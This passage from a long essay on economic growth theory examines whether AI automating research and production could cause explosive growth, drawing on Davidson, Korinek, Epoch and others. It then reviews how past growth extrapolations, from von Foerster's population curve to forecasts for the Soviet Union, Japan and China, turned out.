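But the evidence on single technologies also counts against these models. Jones says one aim of his study with Bloom was to test whether constant research effort yields constant growth at that level, as the models assume. It almost never did in chips, crops, medical treatments or individual firms. Another weakness is that the models require the number of products to grow in exact proportion to the population. If it grew more slowly, research per product would rise and growth would accelerate.

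A newer theory starts from how statisticians measure growth. National accounts compare each year's quantities with the previous year's at the same prices, then link the yearly changes into a chain, rather than adding all goods into one physical quantity. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii 2023) shows that such a chain can rise at a constant percentage rate even if nothing in the economy grows exponentially.

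Suppose one new good appears every year and people buy only the ten newest, spending the same amount on each. Each good's quality-adjusted price falls by 2% a year until people stop buying it. People's money then buys 2% more than it did a year earlier, so measured growth stays at about 2% a year indefinitely, even though no good's price falls by more than about a fifth and the number of new goods per year never changes.

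Growth in Horii's theory depends on a steady supply of new goods, prices that fall as goods age, and spending that keeps moving away from old goods. The theory therefore predicts that measured growth can continue without population growth. His basic version assumes a constant population, so it shows how growth could stay steady without more researchers, but not why adding so many of them made so little difference. It also assumes that a constant research effort keeps producing new goods at a constant rate. If new goods are getting harder to invent, as productivity improvements seem to be, growth would fade in this theory too.

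In the 2024 version of the paper, Horii warned that measured growth might not represent rising welfare in the long run, but in the October 2025 revision he finds that it is closely related to how fast welfare rises in money terms.

### The knife-edge problem

Constant growth is hard to produce in a model. The accelerating models produce it only if their scale effect, B, is exactly zero. Economists call such a requirement a knife-edge condition. Romer's model has one too, because β must be exactly zero. Horii cites Jakub Growiec's proof that any model of exponential growth must contain at least one such condition.

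Semi-endogenous theory allows β to have any positive value, but it does so by relying on a different knife-edge assumption, that population grows at a constant percentage rate. Jones defends this assumption on the grounds that people, like bacteria, reproduce in proportion to their number. Nothing comparable forces inventions to appear in proportion to existing technology. He doubts that better training for researchers could substitute for growth in their number. For skills to grow exponentially, a child whose parents had twice the skills of another child's parents would have to learn twice as much in each hour of school, and there is essentially no evidence for that.

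Roodman argues that steady growth essentially never occurs in a standard growth model if the economy itself produces every input, including population, and no input grows at a rate fixed from outside. In his view, economists get steady growth by assuming it. Falling returns to research don't necessarily prevent acceleration in his model, because extra output also pays for more people, machines and skills. He agrees with Jones that population is the most plausible outside source of constant growth, but points out that US population growth has fallen sharply since the 1820s, while growth in income per person has not.

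The American population grew 2.9% a year in the 1820s and 0.7% a year in the 2010s. With Jones's ratio of 1/3, those rates would support income growth of about 1% and 0.2% a year. If American population growth had driven American income growth, the part it supported should have shrunk by three-quarters.

This isn't quite a fair test of the semi-endogenous formula. American firms use ideas from the whole world, and the formula depends on the number of researchers, which grew four times as fast as the workforce in the five leading countries. But on this defence, population growth no longer explains why economic growth was steady. Rising schooling and a rising research share must have made up the difference, and the theory doesn't explain why they rose at the speed needed to keep growth steady, so the steadiness is partly a coincidence in Jones's account too.

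Jones expects growth to slow because these shares can't keep rising forever. Roodman finds it hard to rule out either that the steady period is a century-long departure from accelerating growth or that it is the start of a slowdown. His view makes the last two centuries a weaker guide to the future than they seem, but it gives no indication of when the steady period would end or whether growth would then speed up or slow down.

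B must be exactly zero for growth to stay constant forever, but it only has to be small to fit the 150-year record, as long as the present pattern lasts. If growth starts at 2% and B is 0.05, growth reaches only 2.35% after 150 years. If B is −0.05, it falls to 1.74%. Annual growth varies so much that either path would be hard to tell from a constant rate. With B at 0.05, growth that started at 2% would take more than 900 years to reach 30%, so an acceleration too slight to notice in the record can't produce explosive growth this century. That would take a change in the growth process itself, such as a new way to increase the number of researchers.

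## What the models predict if machines do research and production

Machines that could do research would increase the number of researchers without population growth. If they could also do every other job, people could use part of the economy's output to buy more labour, just as they now use it to buy more equipment. Many standard growth models then predict accelerating growth, though they predict steady or fading growth today.

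### The broken link and how AI could restore it

*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) calls an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines are accumulable because people invest part of what they produce. Labour was accumulable too, until the demographic transition, when higher output stopped leading to a larger population. Davidson dates this change to about 1880 in the leading economies and thinks it is probably why growth stopped accelerating.

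He then imagines a robot that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Total labour becomes the number of people plus the number of robots, and an economy that produces more can build more robots. The old loop from ideas to output to people and back to ideas would return, with robots in place of people.

The argument is weaker if the acceleration ended for another reason, such as research becoming harder. Davidson found that, in various growth models, twentieth-century growth would have kept accelerating if population had still responded to output, even though research was becoming harder. In the same models, the demographic transition would have ended the acceleration even if research had become harder much more slowly. These results support his explanation only to the extent that the models are reliable.

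The economist Anton Korinek is less sure that one mechanism explains the record. In his review of Davidson's draft, *Comments on GWP Growth*, he suggests that several unrelated processes may have produced both the long acceleration and the steady modern rate. He compares extrapolating either pattern to taking the growth in the size of the largest animals up to the time of the dinosaurs and projecting it forward, which would have predicted animals tall enough to reach the moon.

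Even if Davidson is right, the long-run models can't predict when growth will accelerate. In Roodman's fitted curve, growth first reaches 30% in 2043, with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson doesn't adopt that forecast, because the curve assumes a link between output and labour that no longer exists. He would trust such models again only if AI could replace human workers. Korinek agrees, and adds that forecasters therefore can't use the existing growth process to predict when such AI will arrive. They would need evidence that technology has gradually become a better substitute for labour over the past two centuries, and Korinek saw no clear sign of this in the data.

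### When machines can do every job

Standard growth models describe today's economy with an equation such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, A is technology, K is capital, L is labour and α is capital's share of income, about one-third. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26%, because there are no extra workers to use the new machines. Investment therefore can't sustain growth on its own.

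If machines can do every job, labour becomes another kind of capital. Doubling the machines now doubles output:

Y = A × K

Here A is the yearly output of one unit of capital. If people invest a share s of output, and a fraction δ of the capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = s × A − δ

With constant technology, this economy grows at a constant rate. If technology keeps improving, growth keeps speeding up. In today's economy, by contrast, a single improvement in technology raises the level of income but does not permanently change its growth rate.

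Suppose capital is worth three years' output, so A is one-third. If people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital grows by 3.3% a year. Doubling A raises this to 11.7%. Growth of 30% a year requires an A of 1.4, so a machine would have to produce output worth its cost in less than nine months.

### When machines do only research

Suppose people still make the goods while machines do all the research. If people spend a fixed share of output on machine researchers, and the price of each stays the same, the number of researchers rises in proportion to output.

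With a constant population and α at one-third, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by 1.5%, because the richer economy also accumulates more capital. It can therefore afford 1.5% more researchers. Putting this into the semi-endogenous equation from the previous section gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(1.5λ − β)

where λ allows for duplicated discoveries and β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. Growth accelerates only if β is less than 1.5λ. With λ at 1, the estimate of 3.1 for the US economy is about twice too high, so growth fades.

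AI could still cause a large temporary boost to growth. If it suddenly increased research effort tenfold, technology growth would jump from 1% a year to 10%, then fall to 3.8% after ten years and 1.7% after thirty, provided capital kept pace.

The fading also depends on the assumption that machine researchers never get cheaper. If their number grew by 35% a year, as the number of transistors on a chip did, technology would grow by about 11% a year in the long run (35% / 3.1). The computing power available for AI has recently grown even faster, doubling every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Rising investment has driven much of this growth, but investment can't keep rising as a share of world output forever.

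The table compares three simulated economies in which technology initially improves by 1% a year. In the first, machines do all the production, but technology keeps improving by 1% a year regardless of output. In the second, machines do only research, and capital keeps pace with output. In the third, machines do both, and a fixed share of them does research. The first and third use the investment figures above. In the second and third, λ is 1 and β is 3.1.

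| Year | Output growth: production only | Output growth: research only | Output growth: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 5.2% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| 20 | 6.2% | 1.1% | 6.5% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| 40 | 8.4% | 0.9% | 10.8% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 0.8% | 15.2% |
| 60 | 11.2% | 0.8% | 24.0% |

Growth reaches 30% in about year 64 when machines do both research and production, compared with about year 141 when they do only production. Falling returns to research slow the acceleration in the third economy but don't stop it, because the number of machine researchers grows faster and faster. Growth there eventually follows the hyperbolic equation, with a scale effect of λ / (1 + λ + β), or about 0.2, which is less than half of Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for the historical record.

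### Which numbers come from history

The form of the research equation and the value of 3.1 for β come from historical data, while the rough investment rate and the ratio of capital to output come from present-day economies. The most important assumption, that machines can do every job, cannot come from any historical series.

The starting value of A is also a guess. The figure of one-third comes from today's economy, where capital is worth about three years' output, but today's capital works alongside people. In an economy without workers, a unit of capital might produce much less or much more. If A started at 1, the third economy would grow by 21% a year from the start and reach 30% after about nine years instead of 64.

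A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the cost of building and running machines that replace workers. Fitting the models more closely to ancient GWP would not help with that estimate.

### If machines can do 90% of tasks

The main objection to these predictions is that machines may not be able to do everything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argue that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They draw on William Baumol's account of cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in some industries, their products become cheap, and people spend a growing share of their income on services where productivity has barely risen.

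Suppose making one unit of a product requires ten essential tasks of ten hours each. Machines take over nine of them at negligible cost. Workers can then spend all 100 hours on the tenth task, so output rises tenfold. Further improving the machines that do those nine tasks doesn't raise output, because each unit still needs ten hours of human work.

A one-time tenfold rise in output, spread over twenty years, adds about 12% a year. At 30% a year, the economy would complete that rise in under nine years. A bottleneck can therefore allow explosive growth for a while but still prevent it from lasting. If people automated 99% of the hours, output could rise a hundredfold, enough for almost eighteen years of 30% growth.

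Few tasks are that indispensable. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. The table shows total output as machines do more and more of nine tasks while human output of the tenth stays the same. All ten tasks start with equal weight, and total output starts at 1.

| Output of the nine automated tasks | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
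|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 5.3 | 7.9 | 8.7 |
| 100 times as much | 9.2 | 63 | 83 |
| 1,000 times as much | 9.9 | 501 | 816 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, total output can never rise more than tenfold. By the second row, the human task takes 92% of spending, up from 10%. With an elasticity of 1 or more, output has no upper limit. Davidson notes that in many models, the condition for explosive growth is an elasticity above 1 between capital and labour, so that enough capital could replace any worker.

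Past experience suggests that productivity depends heavily on the tasks machines do badly. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* cites work by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, who found that uneven innovation across industries has slowed total US productivity growth. It adds that research consists of many tasks, so automating most of them has a very different effect from automating all of them.

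Defenders of the explosive forecast can reply that automation wouldn't stop at 90%. If people cut the remaining human hours by 23% every year, output would keep growing by 30% a year. A product that needs ten hours of human work would need 7.7 after one year and 5.9 after two. Davidson similarly argues that automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily, so lasting fast growth needs either a constant stream of new automation or full automation.

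He also thinks people might reorganize work to avoid the tasks machines can't do. That may be impossible where people specifically want a human, such as a carer. But a service that only humans can provide isn't necessarily essential to producing everything else. Whether it holds back growth depends on how much people shift their spending towards it as other things get cheaper.

### Energy, construction, experiments and regulation

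Other limits, such as energy supply, would apply even if machines could do every job. If the economy grew by 30% a year and energy use per unit of output stayed the same, it would need ten times as much energy after about nine years. Greater efficiency could postpone this limit, but if energy supply grew by only 3% a year, output per unit of energy would have to rise by 26% a year to sustain that growth, far faster than anything in the modern record. Korinek thinks access to energy could limit the growth of advanced AI in the short term.

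The simple model also assumes that investment becomes working machines immediately. If each new machine takes a year to build and install, growth that would otherwise be 30% a year falls to about 23%. With a two-year delay, it falls to about 19%. The same two-year delay reduces growth of 3.3% only to 2.9%, so the importance of delays is easy to miss in today's data. Machines that people can build and install within months would mostly avoid this slowdown.

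Some research has to wait for experiments. A crop trial takes a growing season however fast its designer thinks. Experiments in AI research need a lot of computing power, which might limit what additional machine researchers can achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power and got inconclusive results.

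Governments and local residents could also slow growth. According to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Davidson replies that fast growth would give countries a huge incentive to remove such barriers, and that one willing country would be enough. Fast growth in one country would take time to have much effect on the world total. A country with 5% of world output that grew by 30% a year would at first add only about 1.4 percentage points to world growth. If the rest of the world kept growing by 3%, that country would take about thirteen years to reach half of world output.

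Davidson offers several precedents for fast growth. China's economy grew by 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, some businesses grow by 30% a year, and bacteria can double in ten minutes under ideal conditions. None closely resembles a world economy growing by 30% a year. China could copy foreign technology, a growing business buys its supplies from the rest of the economy, and bacteria soon exhaust their food. Still, the precedents show that people can manage organizations that grow very fast. Davidson thinks there is a less than one-half chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, but says he has spent very little time on the question.

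### Two published probabilities and their critics

Davidson asks whether gross world product will grow by more than 30% a year by 2100. He puts the chance of developing sufficiently advanced AI in time above 30%, and the chance that such AI then causes explosive growth above one-third. Multiplying the two gives a probability of more than 10% that AI causes explosive growth by 2100. Without such AI, he thinks growth is most likely to slow because population growth is slowing.

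Growth models contribute only to the second number. The first comes from forecasts of AI development, which differed widely when Davidson wrote. His colleague Ajeya Cotra's draft report put the chance of human-level AI by 2080 at about 70%, while Davidson got about 15% from a method based on earlier technologies. That difference could change the final probability almost fivefold.

One of his reviewers considered 30% growth very unlikely and objected to the claim that a tenfold rise in growth has a precedent. Growth has risen by about three percentage points since antiquity, but the multiple depends on ancient rates, which are tiny and uncertain. A rise to 3% is tenfold if growth started at 0.3% and a hundredfold if it started at 0.03%. Another reviewer found a few decades of explosive growth conceivable but doubted that it would last. At 30% a year, average world income would reach $4 billion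 per person in 46 years, and it isn't obvious why people would want growth to continue after that.

Korinek questions whether GWP would measure the change. GWP counts the goods people consume and the capital they invest in, but mostly leaves out what AI systems use up, such as energy and server maintenance. He imagines two islands, one of humans and one of AIs. The humans sell oil and buy AI services. Output on the AI island doubles almost every year, but AI services are a small part of what the humans buy, and their energy gets more expensive, so the GDP they measure rises only modestly. One of the scenarios he considers most likely is that AI takes off while measured human output stagnates. A forecast of explosive GWP growth could then be wrong even if AI advanced as predicted.

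*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reviews a dozen arguments for and against explosive growth, defined as growth ten times faster than is typical in today's frontier economies. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They warn against much confidence in this estimate, partly because it requires using growth models outside the range where anyone has tested them.

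Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who cite physical limits or scarce inputs rarely calculate how much growth those limits would allow. The criticism is fair, but supporters of explosive growth must also estimate things nobody has observed, such as how well machines could substitute for the last human tasks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls both reports useful thought experiments with limited methods.

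The two probabilities don't strictly conflict, since Davidson's is a lower bound. More evidence about past GWP would do little to narrow the gap, because the main uncertainties are about what AI will be able to do and what will limit it.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent models represent AI development explicitly instead of assuming that machines suddenly become able to do everything. *GATE*, by Epoch AI (2025), which studies trends in AI development, combines a model of how computing power improves AI, a model of automation, and a semi-endogenous growth model. Unlike the simple equations above, it lets investment respond to the economy and includes adjustment costs that penalize rapid changes. Users can try different parameters and policies in an online version. Because the results follow from the model's assumptions, a path with explosive growth is evidence for a forecast only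 as far as those assumptions are credible.

Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects weak links, the tasks that hold back the rest, to slow the acceleration. He accepts the feedback argument without expecting 30% growth soon.

Cunningham and colleagues ask a narrower question, whether AI research could speed itself up without more human researchers or more computing power for training. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps people find better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

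(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. It corresponds to the ratio λ / β in the semi-endogenous equation, and that ratio is about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates that efficiency and effort both triple every year, which makes the return 1.

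The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI capability by combining results from many tests into one score. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. The acceleration therefore continues only if each extra point increases research effort by at least 15% (1 / 6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much productivity actually rises per point, so they make a rough calculation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff later reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is about 60% of what the loop needs to sustain itself. They conclude that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining, but they think the loop is getting stronger.

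Their conclusion depends on inputs that could easily be wrong. In one estimate they cite, algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop already sustains itself. But Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only 4.4%, which is below either threshold. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would mean a lower return to research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

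Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" in a 2026 note published by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI capabilities. The calibration is most useful for identifying what to measure, especially how much a more capable model adds to research.

Feedback could also run through the economy if AI raises output and companies spend the proceeds on more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues use a method from a 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Korinek, which shows that several loops can together sustain acceleration even if none could alone. By their calibration, feedback through total output and training computers would make up the shortfall only if the 16-point rise in capability had nearly tripled GDP. AI's effect on GDP has been far smaller. In a survey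 they cite of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. A single AI company's revenue can grow much faster than GDP, so this feedback may be stronger within the industry than in the whole economy.

Improvements could also spread between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares how strong the feedback is with how quickly further progress gets harder. In its model, AI research as a whole can sustain an acceleration even if no single organization could. A calibration based on one company's staff might therefore miss part of the feedback. The paper also finds that more productive research speeds up progress without necessarily making it self-sustaining, so rapid progress alone doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

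An acceleration in AI research may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which training a model requires two processes and AI can improve only one of them. If each process uses half the computing power, eliminating the one AI can improve only doubles efficiency. The other process then limits progress, as the tenth task did in the example of 90% automation.

AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work. Algorithms are relatively easy to test automatically, while success in many jobs is harder to check. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate only on easily checked tasks than across all of AI's abilities. In the narrower case, AI research could speed up dramatically while GWP growth stayed close to its present rate.

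## How past extrapolations of growth turned out

People have been extending growth trends for more than two centuries, and many of their forecasts can now be checked, unlike forecasts of what AI will do to growth by 2050. In the comparisons below, "10% too high" means that a forecast put population or output at 110 when the true figure was 100.

### An infinite population in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster. They fitted the curve

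population = 179 billion / (years left)^0.99

where the years left run down to 13 November 2026. This is a solution of the hyperbolic equation with a scale effect, B, of about 1.01 (1/0.99), almost exactly what Kremer estimated a generation later. The curve's typical error was about 7%, and they gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way. Roodman suspects that they first chose the date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

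The table compares the curve's mid-year values with the World Bank's population figures, from FRED's *Population, Total for World* (2026). The 2026 figure is the United Nations projection in StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026).

| Year | Curve (billions) | Population (billions) | Error of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10% too low |
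| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4% too low |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 14% too high |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 61% too high |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 3.6 times too high |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 | 58 times too high |

World population stayed ahead of the forecast for three decades and fell behind it only around 1993. The demographer Harold Dorn had written in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly it proved unreliable, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). His prediction had already failed by 1987, when Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*.

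Population growth had fallen below the rate the curve required long before that. Around 1970 population was growing by 2.1% a year and the curve required only 1.8%, so population was pulling ahead of the curve. The two rates met at about 1.9% in 1974 or 1975. By 1987 population was growing by 1.8% a year and the curve required 2.5%, but total population was still above the curve because of its faster growth in earlier decades. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen the forecast failing almost twenty years sooner.

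The equation's forecast failed because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, The Week reports. Women have 2.3 children on average, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to a summary of United Nations figures by IISD, a sustainable development institute. Population growth is births minus deaths, but the equation calculates it from population size alone. This worked while death rates were falling and most families stayed large, but it couldn't account for parents who were richer than their own parents and chose to have fewer children.

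Von Foerster and his colleagues knew about this possibility. They ended their paper by proposing deliberate population control, which they calculated would require cutting the birth rate by about half. Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the human race would become infinite. The historian MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, thinks the article can be read as an argument for reducing the birth rate, though he finds its intent unclear. The old pattern did not continue, so the article was never refuted as a statement of what would happen if it did.

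Demographers also objected at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This is true, but it was little help in judging the forecast, because the curve's doubling time is about half the time left until it reaches infinity. It doesn't fall below nine months until 2025, three decades after the curve stopped matching the actual population.

Assuming a constant rate of population growth would have given a better forecast than the hyperbola. World population grew by about 1.8% a year in the 1950s, judging by Roodman's figure for 1950. Extending that rate from 1960 gives 6.2 billion people in 2000, which is correct, and 9.6 billion in 2025, which is 17% too high. The hyperbola gives 131 billion for 2025. The exact match in 2000 was lucky, because growth first rose above 1.8% and then fell below it. Still, the constant-rate forecast was closer in every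 year in the table after 1960, including the years when the hyperbola seemed accurate. Roodman's curve for gross world product (GWP) has also been too high since 1990.

### The end of the post-war boom

World output grew by 4.9% a year from 1950 to 1973, and a forecaster in 1973 had more than two decades of good annual data to support that rate. But growth slowed to 3.1% a year from 1973 to 2000, so extending the earlier rate gives a world output in 2000 that is 59% higher than the figure in Roodman's series. Most of the slowdown came from income per person, whose growth fell from 2.9% to 1.5% a year.

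In the United States, growth in output per hour of work fell from nearly 3% a year to about half that. Economists took years to accept that the slowdown was lasting. Oil prices had just quadrupled and a deep recession followed, so slow productivity growth looked like a temporary result of both. The trend had fallen, but many people compared output with the old trend and concluded that the economy had idle capacity.

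Rochelle Edge, Thomas Laubach and John Williams studied this delay in a 2007 paper, *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*. They found that economists' long-run forecasts in the 1970s and 1990s closely followed a simple updating rule, the Kalman filter, applied to the data available at the time. Under this rule, a forecaster who expects 3% growth and sees 1.5% lowers the estimate of the trend by only a fraction of the difference, because most surprises turn out to be temporary. If the fraction is a tenth each year, correcting half the error takes between six and seven years.

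That slowness is a reasonable response to noisy data. A forecaster who reacted fully to each year's figure would have announced a lasting change in growth several times a decade. The earlier calculation of how long it takes to detect a break gives a similar delay. But reacting slowly makes forecasts least accurate just after growth changes, when accuracy would be most useful.

Economists still disagree about why the boom ended. One reason is probably that catch-up growth in western Europe and Japan was running out by 1973. This could also explain why growth changed less in the United States, the leading economy, than in the countries behind it, but it doesn't explain the American slowdown.

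### The American productivity revival

US productivity growth picked up again around 1995, from roughly 1.5% a year to nearly 3%. Edge, Laubach and Williams found that forecasters raised their productivity forecasts gradually, just as they had gradually lowered them in the 1970s. By 2000, official forecasters expected much of the improvement to last.

In January 2001 the US Congressional Budget Office projected growth of about 3% a year over the next decade and budget surpluses totalling $5.6 trillion. The economy grew by about 1.7% a year, which left output about 13% below the projection after ten years, and the surpluses became deficits. The financial crisis of 2008 caused part of the shortfall, but productivity growth had already slowed by about 2005 and averaged close to 1.5% from then to 2019.

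James Kahn and Robert Rich thought economists could detect changes in productivity growth faster by looking at more than productivity. In *Tracking the New Economy* (2007), they added data on consumption and labour compensation because, in theory, lasting productivity growth should also raise both. Their model estimates the probability that the economy is in a high-growth or low-growth state. They found that productivity data alone gave too little evidence of a switch between states, but that with the other series their method would have detected the 1990s switch within two years.

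This is an improvement in detecting a change, and a forecaster looking for an AI-driven acceleration could use the same idea. It's much less useful for predicting how long the new rate will last. The record contained only one switch to lower growth and one to higher growth, so it provided almost no evidence about how long a high-growth period lasts. The high-growth period had ended about two years before the paper appeared.

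A common explanation for the revival is that companies learned to use computers and the internet, then reorganized their work around them. A retailer that puts its stock control online becomes more productive, but it can make that gain only once. While thousands of companies make such changes at different times, total productivity grows faster, and the total doesn't show whether these one-time gains are running out.

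### Catch-up growth in the Soviet Union and Japan

In *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean*, Pritchett and Summers (2014) argue that many of the great forecasting errors of the past half century came from treating a country's recent growth as permanent. One of their examples is Paul Samuelson's forecast, in the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, that the Soviet economy had a substantial chance of overtaking the American economy by the 1980s.

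If Soviet output was half of American output in 1961, it had to grow about 3 percentage points a year faster to catch up by 1984. Soviet growth in the 1950s had been fast enough to make this seem possible, but it then slowed, and later editions of the textbook postponed the date. By 1990, the year before the Soviet Union dissolved, its output was about a third of American output on Maddison's figures.

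Soviet planners had raised growth by moving people from farms to factories and by investing a larger share of output in machinery. Neither change can go on forever. If capital earns a third of income, as in the standard production function above, doubling the share of output that a country invests eventually raises output by 41%. If the gain arrives over twenty years, it adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth during that time and nothing afterward. During those twenty years, a forecaster who looks only at total output sees steady, fast growth.

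Until the end of the 1980s, many people made a similar mistake about Japan, expecting it to keep outgrowing everyone else. Japanese income per person grew by roughly 4% a year in the 1980s and by less than 1% a year in the two decades after 1991. Extending the earlier rate over those two decades would have produced a forecast nearly twice the actual income per person.

Japan had a different economic system from the Soviet Union, and its growth made it rich. But much of that growth also came from catching up with the leading economies, and by 1990 little of the gap remained. A collapse in land and share prices determined when growth fell and made the fall much sharper. Even so, a forecaster who had checked the size of the gap would have expected growth to slow at some point.

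### How little one decade predicts about the next

The Soviet Union and Japan could be unrepresentative, so Pritchett and Summers measured how much growth persists in as many as 142 countries. They compared each country's growth in income per person in one decade with its growth in the next. A country that grew one percentage point faster than average in the first decade grew only 0.2 to 0.4 points faster in the second. If growth rates were permanent, it would have grown a full point faster. Past growth explained between 6% and 13% of the differences in later growth.

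The connection almost disappears over a longer gap. Growth in the 1970s had no measurable relationship with growth in the 2000s. Using twenty-year periods to smooth out cyclical ups and downs doesn't change the result much.

This is regression to the mean. A very high growth rate usually reflects some lasting advantage and some good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over. With an average of 2% and a coefficient of 0.3, the best forecast for a country now growing by 10% a year is

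2 + 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 4.4%

Professional forecasters underestimate how much countries' growth rates move back toward the average. The IMF forecasts that Pritchett and Summers examined implied that a country that had grown one percentage point faster than average over the past decade would still grow 0.48 points faster in 2014–2018. In a comparable earlier period, the actual figure was 0.26 points.

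Extrapolation worked well for Denmark, but Denmark was already growing at about the average rate, so regression to the mean gave the same answer. Pritchett and Summers start from its income per person in 1910, extend its pre-war growth rate of 1.9% a year, and get $23,212 for 2010, compared with an actual $23,513. However, they applied only 94 years of growth, counting from 1916. A full century gives about $26,000, which is 11% too high but still close. Denmark also stayed rich. The same exercise would have failed for Argentina, which had about the same income as France and Germany in 1890.

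### China since 2013

Pritchett and Summers applied their regressions to China, where income per person had grown by 9.7% a year in the 2000s. They predicted 5.0% a year for 2013–2023 and 3.3% for the following decade. They considered even 7% a year over the two decades unlikely, since it was about two standard errors above their forecast.

Official Chinese figures imply that income per person grew about 5.6% a year from 2013 to 2023. The table shows how much each growth rate would have over- or underestimated income per person in 2023.

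| Forecast | Growth per year | Error in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the 2000s continues | 9.7% | 47% too high |
| Growth slows to 7% | 7.0% | 14% too high |
| Pritchett and Summers's regression | 5.0% | 5% too low |

The regression did well, especially since it used only China's past growth and income. The IMF's forecast of 6.5% a year for 2014–2018 was almost exactly right, which suggests that growth persists more over five years than over ten. Some economists think the official figures overstate Chinese growth. If the figures overstate it by one percentage point a year, the regression's forecast was slightly too high instead of slightly too low, and the other two forecasts were worse than they appear.

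Pritchett and Summers predicted the shape of the slowdown less well. They expected large, sudden falls in growth to be more likely than gradual ones, and thought that China's authoritarian government and officials' wide discretion over business made a sudden fall even more likely. Outside the pandemic years, China's official growth rate has mostly fallen gradually. It was still around 5% in 2024, so their forecast for the second decade may turn out too low.

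The Chinese case also shows how extending national trends can produce an acceleration in a world forecast. If China and India had kept their growth rates of the 2000s while everyone else grew by 2% a year, world growth would have been 3.5% in the first decade and 4.5% in the second, because the two fastest economies would have made up a growing share of world output. Assuming regression to the mean instead, Pritchett and Summers get 2.5% and then 2.3%. Both forecasts treat the technological frontier the same way. A reader who sees world growth rising in a long-range projection should check whether the rise comes from countries that the forecaster has assumed will keep catching up.

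### Accelerations that forecasters missed

Forecasters have also expected too little growth. Thomas Malthus published his *Essay on the Principle of Population* in 1798, when parts of the British economy were already growing faster. He argued that population, if unchecked, doubles every 25 years, as it had in the American colonies, while food production could at best rise by a fixed amount over the same period. Philippon later found this linear pattern in productivity.

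In an example for Britain, Malthus calculated that if seven million people began with enough to eat, a century of unchecked growth would produce 112 million people but food for only 35 million. He expected hunger, disease and later marriage to keep the population below 112 million. He predicted that something would always hold population back, and that most people would stay poor.

In 1901 Great Britain had 37 million people, partly fed by imports, and their average income was more than twice that of 1800. Malthus had described the past well, and a statistical test on five centuries of flat English wages would have supported him. He did not foresee that productivity would eventually grow faster than population, or that birth rates would then fall.

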